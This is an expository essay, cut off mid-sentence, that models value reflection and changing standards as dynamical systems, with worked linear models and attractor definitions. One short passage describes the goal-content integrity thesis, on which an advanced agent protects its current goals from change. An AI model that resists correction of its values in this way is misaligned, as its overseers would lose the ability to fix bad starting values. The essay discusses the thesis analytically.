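# Value reflection that revises its own standards, treated as a dynamical system

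## Values, standards and the claim that reflection settles

In value reflection, an agent examines what it cares about and changes it for reasons. For example, someone might ask herself whether she gives strangers too little thought, and afterwards give them more. The best-known philosophical account is reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls set out for ethics in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments in the light of argument and theory. A person starts from her moral judgments, looks for general principles that would account for them, and where the two clash, revises one or the other until they agree.

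The word "equilibrium" suggests that this adjusting eventually stops. Whether it does can be studied with the theory of dynamical systems, the general mathematical theory of how things change over time. A dynamical system is a set of possible states and a law by which one state follows another. In reflection, the state is what the agent cares about, and the law is how the agent revises what it cares about. This description works well enough as long as the law stays fixed. But an agent that reflects for long may also revise its idea of what a good reason is, and then the law changes along with the state.

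### One person and one number

A simple example of the difficulty is a person deciding how much weight animal suffering deserves relative to human suffering. Her *value* is that weight, a number v. At v = 0, animal suffering counts for nothing, and at v = 1, a given amount of suffering counts the same in a pig as in a human.

She has two sources of guidance, her verdicts on cases and the general principles she finds plausible. If a barn were burning with a farmhand and a herd of pigs inside, she would get the farmhand out first, however large the herd. Together, such verdicts imply a weight of 0. Her principles, which include the principle that equal suffering counts equally whoever feels it, imply a weight of 1. Her *standard* is how far she trusts verdicts on cases against general principles. Let s be the share of her trust that goes to principles, so that at s = 1 she goes by principles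 alone and at s = 0 by cases alone. Her standard then gives a weight of s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0 = s.

An *update rule* is the function that turns her present weight into her next one. She is cautious, and in each round of reflection she moves only half way from the weight she has to the weight her standard recommends:

next v = v + ½(s − v)

The standard determines which function is used. If two people both have the value 0.5, but one trusts only principles and the other trusts only cases, the first moves to 0.75 at the next step and the second moves to 0.25.

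Real standards rarely reduce to one number, and s could measure something other than trust in principles. The online essay *Value systematization* describes agents that replace many particular values with fewer, broader ones. These agents trade off simplicity against preserving their existing values, two aims the essay calls "meta-values". The balance between these aims would serve equally well as s.

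### Reflection under a fixed standard

In the first case, if she always trusts principles alone, the rule becomes next v = (v + 1)/2. From a weight of 0 she moves to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Each round halves the remaining distance to 1, so after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the original distance is left. Someone who begins at 2, and so counts animal suffering double, moves down to 1.5, then 1.25. From any starting weight, enough rounds bring v as close to 1 as one likes.

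The weight 1 is a *fixed point* of this rule, a state that the rule leaves unchanged. Someone who starts near a fixed point may still move away from it. A contrarian who doubles her distance from 1 in each round would also stay at 1 if she started exactly there, but from 0.9 she moves to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.2. An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that nearby starting points approach in the long run, so 1 is an attractor for the cautious reflector but not for the contrarian.

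Mathematicians define attractors in different ways, and Milnor's *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985) found no agreement on which definition is the most useful. His later lecture notes, *Attraction and Repulsion* (2001), require that an attractor stay put and that points starting near it both remain near it and converge to it. Points can converge without remaining near. The notes give a rule on a circle under which every point ends at the same place, but some points that start very close to it first travel most of the way round. Similarly, a person might always return to her view in the end, even though the slightest doubt sends her through every other view first. Her eventual return would be of little use if she had to act before then.

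The *basin* of an attractor is the set of starting points that end at it. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water flows toward the lowest point. Most people who talk about values converging have a similar picture in mind, in which a ball rolls to the floor of whichever valley it starts in. The example has one valley, and its basin is the whole line.

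A fixed rule can also have several attractors. Milnor's notes include the rule that sends a weight v to v²(3 − 2v), which could describe someone who finds arguments for the side she already favors slightly more convincing. If her weight starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.648, then 0.716, and continues toward 1, and if it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.352, then 0.284, and continues toward 0. Between 0 and 1, only a weight of exactly one half stays unchanged. The whole interval from 0 to 1 is also an attracting set, since weights that start slightly outside it move into it. This is why MathWorld's *Attractor* reserves the term for sets that do not break up into smaller attractors with their own basins. The restriction is useful in arguments about values because knowing that reflection brings everybody's weight into the range from 0 to 1 does not tell us whether they will agree.

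Milnor adds in a footnote that a group of evolutionary biologists once objected to the word "attractor" because it seemed to them to imply a purpose. He replies that the word describes where typical paths go and does not imply that any agency pulls them there. This warning is needed even more in ethics. Even if everyone ends at a weight of 1, that does not show that 1 is the right weight, because a standard that trusts cases alone sends everyone to 0 just as reliably. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues similarly in *Values determined by "stopping" properties* that the result of extrapolating human values depends more on the conditions under which the process stops than on the initial values. In the one-valley example, the starting weight has no effect on the endpoint.

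All these rules describe *autonomous* systems, in which the next state depends only on the present state, by a fixed law. Charó, Sciamarella and colleagues (2025), in *Topological variability modes of the wind-driven ocean circulation*, explain that the solutions of an autonomous system depend only on how long it has been running, whereas those of a *non-autonomous* system, whose law varies, depend separately on when it started and when one looks. They study an ocean under changing winds. The reflecting person would also be a non-autonomous system if her trust followed her current teacher, and a teacher who favours principles alone were replaced after three years by one who favours cases alone. With one round of reflection a year, three rounds from a weight of 0 would bring her to 0.875 under the first teacher but leave her at 0 under the second.

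### When the standard moves with the value

Reflective equilibrium, at least in the wide form that Rawls endorsed, allows the standard itself to be revised. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders mostly refuse to specify in advance what counts as justification, or even as consistency, and leave that to the process itself. Rawls called a person's firmest convictions "provisional fixed points". They are fixed only in the sense that she holds on to them for now, which is much weaker than the mathematical sense.

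An argument by Peter Singer shows how someone might come to question a standard. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to save the five. Singer attributes the difference to evolution. He argues that pushing someone to his death was possible throughout human prehistory, so people have inherited a strong reaction to it, and he sees no moral significance in that. Someone who is convinced can keep considering such verdicts but correct them in the light of Singer's theory, or she can stop considering them. In the terms used here, the first is a change of value under the old standard and the second is a change of standard. The two may lead to the same judgment at first, but they differ at the next case, because under the new standard she no longer considers such verdicts.

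In Singer's example, the pressure on the standard comes from a theory about human psychology, but it can also come from the value under revision. Suppose the person in the running example starts again at a weight of 0, trusting principles alone. As she gives animals more weight, she pays more attention to particular animals and comes to think that looking closely at them is a better guide than any formula, so she trusts principles less. Say her trust is always s = 1 − v/2. In the first round she moves to 0.5, as before. But her trust in principles has now dropped to 0.75, which is therefore the weight her standard recommends, and the next round takes her only to 0.625. By then the recommended weight has fallen to about 0.69. Her weight keeps rising and the recommended weight keeps falling as they converge on two thirds.

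The original landscape had a single valley with its floor at 1, and nothing in it marked two thirds. She took every step toward what she regarded as right at the time, but the valley moved because she did. Reflection of this kind may still settle, but one cannot tell whether or where from the original landscape alone.

The fixed landscape is easy to recover when the dependence is this simple. Her trust, s, is a function of her weight, v, so substituting s = 1 − v/2 into the update rule gives next v = v/4 + ½, an unchanging rule with a single attractor at two thirds. This requires a law for how her standards change that does not itself change. Suppose she notices that her trust in principles has been following her sympathies, thinks this disreputable, and starts to correct it. Then the formula for s no longer holds, and recovering the fixed landscape requires finding a law behind that change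 too.

Janson and Kloeden (2018), in *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields*, study systems whose law of motion evolves, as a possible model of cognition. They write that the existence of an attractor in such a system "needs to be proved", and they prove it on the assumption that motion far from the centre always points back inward. The attractor is of a special kind, because under a changing law the concept divides into forward attractors (where paths go from now on) and pullback attractors (where paths are now if they began ever longer ago). Their result helps only partly here. In the version they analyse, the state does not influence the law, so one can work out the law's whole history first and then the behaviour. That isn't possible for the person in the example, because her weight and her standard alter each other.

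### Settling, settling somewhere, and not settling

When an agent's reflection also revises the standards it reflects by, its values have three possible long-run outcomes. They can settle on the same endpoint from every start, settle on an endpoint that depends on the start, or never settle. Small changes in how the person's trust responds to her weight are enough to produce each outcome. In every row below, she moves halfway to what her current standard recommends, and the rows differ only in how her trust responds.

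| Her trust in principles, s | Weights from a start of 0.4 | Weights from a start of 0.6 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 0.7, 0.85, 0.925, … toward 1 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, … toward 1 | One endpoint |
| Falls gently as v grows (s = 1 − v/2) | 0.6, 0.65, 0.663, … toward ⅔ | 0.65, 0.663, 0.666, … toward ⅔ | One endpoint |
| 0 while v is below ½, 1 above | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, … toward 0 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, … toward 1 | Endpoint depends on the start |
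| 1 while v is below ½, 0 from ½ up | 0.7, 0.35, 0.675, … | 0.3, 0.65, 0.325, … | Never settles |

When values and standards reinforce each other, the endpoint of reflection depends on its starting point. A person who already cares a good deal about animals may come to see her verdicts on cases as prejudice in favour of her own species, and so rely more on principles, while someone who cares little finds the principles far-fetched and relies more on cases. They end as far apart as they can, each satisfied by her own standards. Rawls allowed for something like this, granting that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that both her initial judgments and the course of her reflection may affect where she ends up. Accidents during reflection can also change the endpoint. Armstrong, in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, imagines someone trying to reconcile preserving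 human cultures with individual freedom. The balance is hard to strike, and if at any moment he simply drops one of the two, everything becomes easier and the missing value is unlikely to return.

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table shows her weight approaching a permanent alternation between one third and two thirds, although each step is an improvement by the standard she holds when she takes it. This pair of weights is an attractor by the usual definitions, which allow an attractor to be a set of states that the system keeps moving through. So proving that an attractor exists doesn't prove that anyone's values settle. Values can also fail to settle without cycling. The philosopher David Copp objected that reflective equilibrium offers a drifting standard of justification, since a person can change her mind while the relevant facts stay the same. In a comment under Armstrong's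 essay, Kaj Sotala doubts that values have an endpoint. He argues that if they are adaptations to an environment that includes society and culture, they will keep changing as long as society does. He suggests focusing more on which process of change people would prefer and less on the final state.

Whether reflection settles matters to writers who define good values as those reflection would yield. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, for example, a powerful AI would act on what humanity would want after idealized reflection. Such a definition picks out a single set of values only if reflection has one endpoint. If the endpoint depends on the start, the definition has to specify whose starting point counts and in what order the arguments come. If reflection never settles, someone has to choose when to stop it, and that choice partly determines the resulting values.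 Armstrong is uneasy even about reflection that settles, because a process that stops wherever the agent feels no further urge to change could stop very far from anything people now value. He would penalise the process for moving away from its starting point.

The other group expects advanced agents to freeze their goals. According to the goal-content integrity thesis, an agent that judges every proposed change by its current goals will protect those goals. As an update rule, this is next v = v. Every state is a fixed point and none is an attractor, because an agent pushed from 0.4 to 0.5 neither returns nor moves further, and defends 0.5 from then on. Such an agent is stable in the sense that its values do not change on their own, but its reflection would never correct bad starting values, and people who define good values by reflection are counting on that correction.

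## Writing down a model in which the standards also change

In the examples so far, the person's standard was either constant or a formula in her weight. But a standard can also depend on its own past. Two people who give animals the same weight today may trust principles to very different degrees, and then their weights will differ tomorrow. A model of this has to track the standard as well as the value, and its builder must first choose what counts as the state of the system and what counts as the fixed law.

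### Rules, mechanisms and criteria

Most modelers make that choice without discussing it. *Life as Complex Systems* spells out the usual assumption that states evolve by a rule they cannot change. It argues that biology needs a "dynamics of dynamics", in which the rule forms and changes together with the states. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) attempts this for societies and their technologies by separating state variables from rule variables and letting each act on the other. For a reflecting agent, the values would be state variables and the standards would be rule variables.

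Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, offers a more detailed scheme, meant to cover both people and machines. He divides a system's organization into functional rules, modification mechanisms and evaluation criteria. Functional rules constrain a whole class of operations, as a habit or a policy does. Modification mechanisms change these rules, and evaluation criteria select or judge the changes. The person's weight for animal suffering is a functional rule, since it bears on every choice she makes that affects animals. Her mechanism is moving halfway toward the recommended weight. Her trust in principles is a criterion, Koch's word for a standard.

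Koch writes O for these three parts together, x for the system's momentary state and W for its environment. The update is then

(next x, next O) = F(x, O, W)

In an ordinary dynamical system, F would return only a new x. In Koch's version, it also returns a new organization, so rules, mechanisms and criteria can all differ from one moment to the next. F itself has no time index, so the law governing these changes stays fixed.

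He then sorts self-modification into four regimes by the deepest part it reaches. In the fixed regime, the system acts without changing its organization, as when the person orders a vegetarian lunch because of the weight she already has. In the local regime, a low-level rule changes, such as the weight itself. In the structural regime, a control rule or a mechanism changes. For example, she might start moving all the way to the recommended weight instead of halfway. In the evaluative regime, the criterion changes, and she comes to trust principles less than she did. How deep a change goes is independent of whether the system is aware of it. Koch calls a change reflexive when the system's own representation of what it is changing helps cause the change, and blind otherwise. Someone's trust in principles could fade over twenty years without her noticing, and that would still be an evaluative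 change.

Whether a system modifies itself also depends on where one draws its boundary. When an engineer retrains a neural network, only the larger system of network plus engineer has modified itself. Similarly, when a friend talks someone out of a moral conviction, a modeler can treat the friend as part of that person's reflection or as an outside influence, and the two choices lead to different models.

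Koch is cautious about how often the evaluative regime occurs. He writes that psychotherapy and life-changing experiences are suggestive, but that no single case demonstrates that a person or machine has knowingly revised an ultimate criterion from within. Even AI agents that edit their own code, he notes, keep selection criteria that people set from outside. In *An Open-Ended Approach to Understanding Local, Emergent Conservation Laws in Biological Evolution*, Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) observe that when one computer program changes another, the program making the changes is usually static and comes from outside the system. They ask whether the endless novelty found in biology needs a third layer, a rule that changes the rule that changes the rules, and leave the question open. Few well-documented systems therefore show how standards change, so any equation for that change is mostly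 an assumption.

### Judging a change of criterion

According to Koch, a system can make a definite judgment only if something stays fixed while it does so. He calls this local evaluative closure, and it requires only temporary stability. When the person compares her present weight with the one her standard recommends, the standard has to stay fixed during the comparison, but she may revise it in the next round.

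This gets harder when she is judging the criterion itself. Suppose she trusts principles alone and considers giving cases equal weight. If she approves the change by her old criterion, then in a sense that criterion still governs, since she used it to adopt the new one. If she approves it on some other basis, such as a wish for her opinions to be coherent, that basis is a further criterion, and she has to say what it is and how it relates to the first. Koch calls this the evaluative lock. He describes three ways in which criteria could still change. The environment may reshape them without any decision, a person may commit herself to an experience that will alter her preferences in ways she can't foresee, and a system that can be copied may try out the change on a copy and judge the result from its current standpoint. He thinks each still keeps some context from which the system undertakes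 or judges the change, and he does not claim to have removed the difficulty.

Anyone who writes down a model has to decide what stays fixed, because the model needs a definite law for how the standard changes. If the law moves the standard toward the value at some rate, nothing in the model justifies that rate. Adding the rate to the state would make it revisable too, but then the law for revising the rate would stay fixed.

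An agent that follows a fixed law may still be able to question every standard it holds. The law describes what the agent does, and the agent need not appeal to it or even know it. A person's brain presumably obeys the same physics throughout her life, even when she abandons the moral principle she was most sure of.

### Values and standards as one joint state

Suppose that the next value and the next standard depend only on the present value and the present standard. The pair (v, s) can then be treated as a single point in a plane, the *joint state*. Each point always has the same successor, so the process is autonomous no matter how much the standard changes. A cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by a common rule) whose rule depends on the grid's current pattern is autonomous for the same reason.

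Fiske (2026), in *Dynamic Level Sets*, takes the opposite view. He writes that a system that can add, replace or delete its own rules is generally non-autonomous "because the rules governing its behavior can change as a function of time". Much of this disagreement is about what counts as part of the state. A computer program that rewrites itself has rules that change as it runs. But if the state includes everything in memory, including the program, the processor turns each state into the next in the same way throughout. Fiske's own machine is different because it reconfigures itself at every step using bits from a quantum random number generator. Nothing in the machine's state determines those bits, so including more of the machine in the state would not produce a fixed law.

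Someone who could see only the person's values would also think that her law was changing, because they couldn't see the standard that helps determine her next values. From a weight of 0.5 she moves to 0.625 if her standard recommends 0.75, and to 0.75 if it recommends 1, so no single function of v gives the next v. In an appendix to *Evolving Network Model that Almost Regenerates Epileptic Data*, Manjunath (2016) makes the general point that someone who observes only one of the two variables of an autonomous system can't in general describe it by one map, but can describe it by a family of maps that varies with time.

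The joint process is non-autonomous when outside events drive the standards, as they do for the person whose teachers replace each other on a fixed schedule. A system is called a skew product if the driver affects the state but the state doesn't affect the driver. Kloeden, Pötzsche and Rasmussen (2011), in *Limitations of pullback attractors for processes*, recommend this form for such cases. If the person picks her teachers according to her sympathies, the influence runs both ways and the choice of teacher belongs in the state. If an agent passes through the same joint state twice and goes on differently, then something outside is acting on it, chance is involved, or the model lacks a variable.

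Any process becomes autonomous if one adds enough variables, so the choice of variables matters. A standard is a much better variable to add than the date because a standard can stop changing. *Stochastic dynamics learning with state-space systems* (2025) notes that adding the date is enough to make a process autonomous, since a law that depends on the date is a fixed law for the pair of state and date. But the date always increases, so the enlarged system never comes to rest or returns to an earlier state. Behtash, Kamata and Martinez (2026) point out in *Conley index theory for asymptotically autonomous systems and UV-to-IR connections* that such a system has no compact invariant sets, meaning that no bounded region holds a path for all time, and so it has no ordinary attractors. They repair this by compressing infinite time into a finite interval, which works if the law approaches a fixed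 limit in the distant past and another in the distant future.

The argument assumes a state space with room for every value and standard the agent might come to have. *Life as Complex Systems* gives the example of a dividing cell, where each division adds new variables. Similarly, someone may acquire a concern for ecosystems that was not part of her earlier outlook. The model can allow for this by using lists of any length as states. The law can remain fixed, but we can no longer picture the state as a point moving in a plane.

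### A linear model of mutual revision

The simplest model in which values and standards revise each other has two equations:

next v = v + a(s − v)

next s = s + b(v − s)

The first equation is the update rule from the earlier examples, with a step size a in place of one half. From now on, s is the weight the standard recommends, and it may lie outside the range from 0 to 1. The second equation moves the standard toward the value. If a person's standard recommends a weight of 1, meaning complete trust in principles, but 0.5 seems right to her on reflection, she takes this as some evidence against the standard and adjusts it part of the way. The number b is how far she adjusts it. The model and the derivations and numbers that follow from it are original illustrations, not findings from the literature on values. The algebra is short enough to check by hand.

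Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the gap between standard and value:

next s − next v = (1 − a − b)(s − v)

Each round multiplies the gap between the value and the standard by 1 − a − b. If a + b is between 0 and 2, this factor is between −1 and 1, so the gap shrinks toward zero.

To find out where they agree, multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, and add them. The terms with (s − v) cancel, so that

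b × next v + a × next s = bv + as

The quantity bv + as never changes. In the end v and s are equal to some common number L, so (a + b)L must equal the amount that was there at the start, and

L = (b v₀ + a s₀)/(a + b)

where v₀ and s₀ are the starting value and the starting standard.

With a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and a starting standard of 1, someone whose weight starts at 0 moves to 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656, while her standard falls to 0.75, 0.688 and 0.672. Her weight and standard both approach 0.67. For someone whose weight starts at 0.6, they approach 0.87. Although the two people start with the same standard and revise by the same law, a third of the initial difference between their weights remains.

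The run from 0 has the same weights as the earlier person whose trust was always 1 − v/2, and s = 1 − v/2 holds throughout the run because 0.25v + 0.5s stays at 0.5. In the earlier example the formula was part of the law, so it applied to everybody and everybody ended at two thirds. In the linear model it is true only of this run, and the run from 0.6 follows s = 1.3 − v/2. An observer who watched only one person reflect could not tell which of the two models was right.

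The agent can rest at any point where v = s, and each of these points has *neutral stability*. If an outside event shifts value and standard together by the same amount, the agent stays at the new point. Raising only the value by 0.3 makes the agent settle 0.1 higher than before, and raising only the standard by 0.3 makes it settle 0.2 higher. Every starting point leads to the line v = s, so the line as a whole is attracting, but no single point on it is. We can therefore know that such an agent's values will settle without knowing which values they will settle on.

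The ratio of b to a determines how much the starting value affects the outcome. With b = 0, the standard never moves and the value goes all the way to it, which is reflection under a fixed standard. With a = 0, the value never moves and the standard shifts until it matches. Such an agent would only ever rationalize, but it would end up satisfying its own standard just as completely. Multiplying a and b by the same small number slows the process without changing where it ends.

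An observer who sees only the values can still recover the fixed law by comparing each change with the one before. Since each change in v is a times the gap, it is also 1 − a − b times the previous change. From a start of 0 the changes are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.031, and from 0.6 they are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.0125, each a quarter of the last. An observer who knew this factor could predict the endpoint after the first round. For example, the person who moved from 0.6 to 0.8 will end at 0.6 + 0.2/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87.

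Mathematically, value and standard behave like two people who keep moving toward each other's opinions. This is the DeGroot model of opinion formation, in which everyone repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the group's. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) gives the general result that any consensus the group reaches is a weighted mean of the starting opinions. An agent with fifty values and ten standards that all average one another would thus behave much like the agent with one of each. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) adds that engineers studying groups of communicating machines later rediscovered some of these models, so their results are also useful.

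### Two convergent revisions that diverge together

Now let a = 1.2 and b = 1. If the standard is fixed, the value overshoots it by a fifth of the gap, then by a fifth of what remains, and quickly settles. If the value is fixed, the standard jumps to it in one round. Each revision therefore converges alone. But when both run together, each moves relative to the other's position in the previous round, and the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2.2 = −1.2, so it changes sign and grows by a fifth every round. From a value of 0 and a standard of 1, the value goes to 1.2, −0.24 and 1.49, while the standard goes to 0, 1.2 and −0.24.

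Divergence of this kind requires a + b to exceed 2, so the agent must either go further than its standard recommends or adjust its standard by more than the whole gap. If a = b = 1, value and standard swap places forever. Smaller revisions, with a + b below 2, avoid both outcomes.

Whether the two revisions happen at once or in turn also matters. If the agent first revises its value and then adjusts its standard to the new value, the factor becomes (1 − a)(1 − b). This always lies between −1 and 1 if each revision converges alone, and for a = 1.2 and b = 1 it is zero, so the agent settles in a single round. Taking turns also changes the endpoint. With the earlier numbers of 0.5 and 0.25 and a start at 0, the agent ends at 0.8 instead of 0.67. Two agents with the same starting point, standards and degree of caution could therefore end up with different values because they revise in a different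 order, a detail that a verbal description of reflection would seldom mention.

### A small bias, and an anchor against it

An agent on a line of neutral endpoints has no defence against a small, steady push. Return to a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, and add a bias of 0.01 to the standard in every round:

next s = s + b(v − s) + 0.01

Perhaps arguments for principles are slightly easier to remember than arguments from cases. The quantity bv + as then rises by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 per round, so the weighted mean of value and standard rises by 0.005/0.75, or about 0.0067. The gap between value and standard levels off at 0.01/0.75, or about 0.013, instead of closing completely. From then on, both rise by about 0.0067 per round, or 0.67 in a hundred rounds.

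This agent's values stay within about 0.013 of what its standard recommends. If someone judged the reflection by how well values and standards agree, as advocates of reflective equilibrium might, it would look nearly finished in every round. The drift is visible only in a comparison over time. In a real agent the drift might reach a limit, since a share of trust cannot rise above 1, but a linear model has no such limit.

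Engineers know this problem from networks of machines designed to agree on a number. *Shifted Interaction Functions* (2026) derives what it calls a linear drift formula for networks with constant biases. One part of the bias sets the whole group's eventual speed, and the rest sets a lasting disagreement among its members. In the two-variable case, these are the drift of 0.0067 and the gap of 0.013. *Bias estimation in sensor networks* (2019) notes that the values in such a network can grow without bound unless someone compensates for the biases. It shows how the machines in many networks can estimate and cancel their biases, though the number they then agree on still depends on the biases and on their starting values. The linear model has the same feature. If the agent rests at 0.67, drifts for fifty rounds and then discovers and removes the bias, the drift stops, but the agent settles at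 1.0 instead of returning to 0.67.

A more robust remedy is an anchor A, a recommendation that the agent never revises and that always pulls on its standard. With a pull of strength 0.1, the second equation becomes

next s = s + b(v − s) + 0.01 + 0.1(A − s)

At rest v must equal s, so the middle term disappears, leaving 0.01 = 0.1(s − A). The only resting point is therefore A + 0.1. The agent ends there from any starting point, and the remaining distance halves about every eleven rounds. The line of neutral endpoints has become a single attractor, and the bias, which previously moved the agent without limit, now displaces it from A by 0.1. In general, the displacement is the bias divided by the strength of the pull. With a pull of 0.01, the same bias would displace the agent by 1.

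In models of opinion, the anchor corresponds to a stubborn member of the group. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) studies how the opinions of people who never change their minds spread to everyone else. It builds on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person mixes the opinions around her with her own initial opinion, giving her initial opinion more weight the more stubborn she is.

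Armstrong's suggestion to penalise reflection for moving away from its starting point amounts to an anchor at the starting value. In the linear model without bias, the agent then returns all the way to the starting value, however weak the pull, because no other force acts along the line of endpoints. If reflection has an endpoint that doesn't depend on where it starts, the value settles between that endpoint and the starting value. For example, if a fixed standard recommends 1 with a step size of 0.5, and a pull of 0.1 draws the value back to 0, the value settles at 0.83. The same penalty could therefore be a mild safeguard for one agent and undo all the reflection of another, so one has to know which kind of agent it is before recommending the penalty.

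An anchor helps only as long as the agent cannot revise it. If the anchor moves a hundredth of the way toward the standard in every round, the three quantities average one another, and every state in which they agree is again a resting point. The bias again causes a drift, now of about 0.0009 per round. This is less than a seventh of the original speed, but the drift continues without limit. If everything is open to revision, an anchor can at best slow the drift in this model. A fixed anchor in the wrong place leads to the wrong values from every starting point.

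### Freezing the standards from one run

Since the standard's changes make the value hard to analyse, it is tempting to record them first. One follows an agent through its reflection, writes down its standard in each round, and then studies the value under that recorded sequence:

next v = v + 0.5(s₀ − v) in the first round, then s₁, s₂ and so on in place of s₀

The frozen model is a non-autonomous system with a known law, a kind of system that already has a good theory. *Bifurcations in Nonautonomous Dynamical Systems* (Pötzsche, 2011) describes the general step, in which replacing a constant parameter with a sequence turns an autonomous equation into a non-autonomous one. The frozen model is exactly right for the recorded run, but it introduces an error when used to work out what would have happened from a different starting point.

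The table compares the two real agents described earlier with the frozen model's prediction for a start of 0.6. That prediction uses the standards recorded from the run that started at 0.

| Round | Start 0: value | Start 0: standard | Start 0.6: value | Start 0.6: standard | Start 0.6: frozen prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
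| 2 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.85 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.656 | 0.672 | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.664 | 0.668 | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.702 |
| Long run | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

The first prediction is correct because both agents begin with the same standard. After that, the frozen model uses standards that an agent starting from 0.6 would never have had, and it predicts that the value falls when it actually rises. In the frozen model, the distance between the values reached from any two starting points halves every round, so they all end at 0.67. This wrongly suggests that the real agent would also end at the same value wherever it started.

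The appearance does not depend on the particular standards. One of Pötzsche's examples has the same form as the frozen model, with each new state equal to half the old one plus a term from a given sequence. For any bounded sequence, exactly one solution stays bounded over the entire past and future, and it attracts all the others. The single attractor therefore comes from the factor of one half alone. If the recording had come from the agent that started at 0.6, every agent in the frozen model would have converged to 0.87, and the result would have looked just as certain.

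Manjunath's work on epilepsy deliberately uses a model of this type. He fits a sequence of connection strengths to a recording of one patient's brain activity, and the resulting network reproduces the recording from an arbitrary starting state. It can do so because the effect of the starting state dies out, a property he calls state-forgetting. He assumes that the brain has this property too, because a seizure today is hardly a consequence of the brain's original state. That may be reasonable for seizures, but whether the starting point leaves a permanent trace on values is in dispute, and a model with frozen standards has an answer built in.

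Freezing the standards is legitimate when they would have changed in the same way whatever the agent's values were, as when teachers come and go on a schedule. We can test this by letting the agent settle at 0.67, raising its value by 0.3 without changing its standard, and waiting for it to settle again. The agent returns to 0.67 if its standard doesn't depend on its value, and settles at 0.77 if the standard responds to its value as in the linear model.

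## Choosing what "attractor" means when the rule changes

When teachers come and go on a schedule, a person's update rule is a different function in each round. Mathematicians define "attractor" in several ways for such cases, and the same agent can have an attractor under one definition and none under another. An agent's values can even move away from its attractor permanently.

### Two times instead of one

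Let x(k) be the person's value in round k. Her reflection follows the process

x(k + 1) = fₖ(x(k))

where fₖ is the update rule in round k. Write φ(k, m, x) for the value in round k of someone who had the value x in round m. Since the system is non-autonomous, both k and m matter, and not only the number of rounds between them.

Fixed points are rare in such a system, because a value stays fixed only if every rule in the sequence leaves it unchanged. In *Stability, instability, and bifurcation phenomena in non-autonomous differential equations*, Langa, Robinson and Suárez replace fixed points with complete trajectories, which are paths that obey the changing rule at every time, past and future. Most systems have many complete trajectories, so the useful ones are those that attract other paths.

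Suppose a teacher who favours principles alone and a teacher who favours cases alone take turns of three years each, forever. Once a year, the person moves halfway to the weight her current teacher recommends, which is 1 or 0. Her weight approaches a repeating six-year cycle of 0.111, 0.556, 0.778, 0.889, 0.444 and 0.222. Whatever weight she starts with, her distance from this cycle halves every year, so the attractor is a weight that changes from year to year.

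An attractor of a process is therefore a family of sets Aₖ, one for each round. Each set is compact (for lists of numbers, closed and bounded), and the family is invariant, meaning that fₖ maps Aₖ exactly onto Aₖ₊₁. In the teachers example, each Aₖ contains a single number.

### Forward, pullback and uniform attraction

The definitions differ in which of the two times goes to infinity. Let B be any bounded set of starting values, and let dist(B, A) be the distance to A from the point of B that is farthest from it. The family is a *forward attractor* if, for every starting round m,

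dist(φ(k, m, B), Aₖ) → 0 as k → ∞

The start is fixed and the observer waits. This answers the question of where an agent's values are heading from now on.

The family is a *pullback attractor* if, for every round k,

dist(φ(k, k − n, B), Aₖ) → 0 as n → ∞

Now we fix the time of observation and move the starting time further and further into the past. Langa and colleagues stress that nothing runs backwards in time, and compare the procedure to taking a measurement today in an experiment that began long ago. For reflection, the question is where an agent's values would be by now if it had started reflecting long ago.

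A *uniform attractor* satisfies the pullback condition at the same speed for every k:

the largest value of dist(φ(k, k − n, B), Aₖ) over all k → 0 as n → ∞

A uniform attractor is more useful in practice because a fixed number of rounds of reflection is enough to bring the values within a given distance of it, whenever the agent began. Grüne, Kloeden and colleagues (2006) explain in *Lyapunov's Second Method for Nonautonomous Differential Equations* that a uniform attractor is always both a forward and a pullback attractor, but an attractor of both these kinds need not be uniform. Suppose someone moves halfway to a fixed recommendation in every round up to round 2, and only 1/k of the way in each later round k. She eventually gets as close to the recommendation as one likes. But halving the distance takes about ten rounds if she starts in round 10 and about a thousand if she starts in round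 1,000, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for every start.

According to Grüne and colleagues, all three notions coincide when the rule is constant or repeats on a regular cycle. The distinction therefore doesn't matter for a fixed landscape or for teachers who take regular turns.

Otherwise, neither forward nor pullback attraction implies the other. If the rule halves x in every round before round 0 and doubles it in every round after, 0 is a pullback attractor. A start n rounds before round 0 has shrunk by a factor of 2ⁿ when the doubling begins, so at any fixed time of observation, x is as close to 0 as we like if the start was early enough. But every nonzero x eventually moves away from 0 without limit, so 0 is not a forward attractor. If the doubling comes first and the halving afterwards, 0 is a forward attractor but not a pullback attractor.

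In that reversed case, Kloeden and colleagues note that every other complete trajectory is also a forward attractor, because they all shrink toward 0 and hence toward one another. So saying that an agent's values approach the forward attractor may not identify a single path. For a pullback attractor, Kloeden and colleagues also require that all its sets lie within one common bound, which makes it unique. It then consists of exactly the complete trajectories that stay bounded.

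### An attractor that the values leave

Kloeden and colleagues give an example in which a pullback attractor exists and is unique, but is of little help in predicting the future. In terms of reflection, let x be how far the person's weight for animal suffering lies above or below the weight customary in her society. Her rule is

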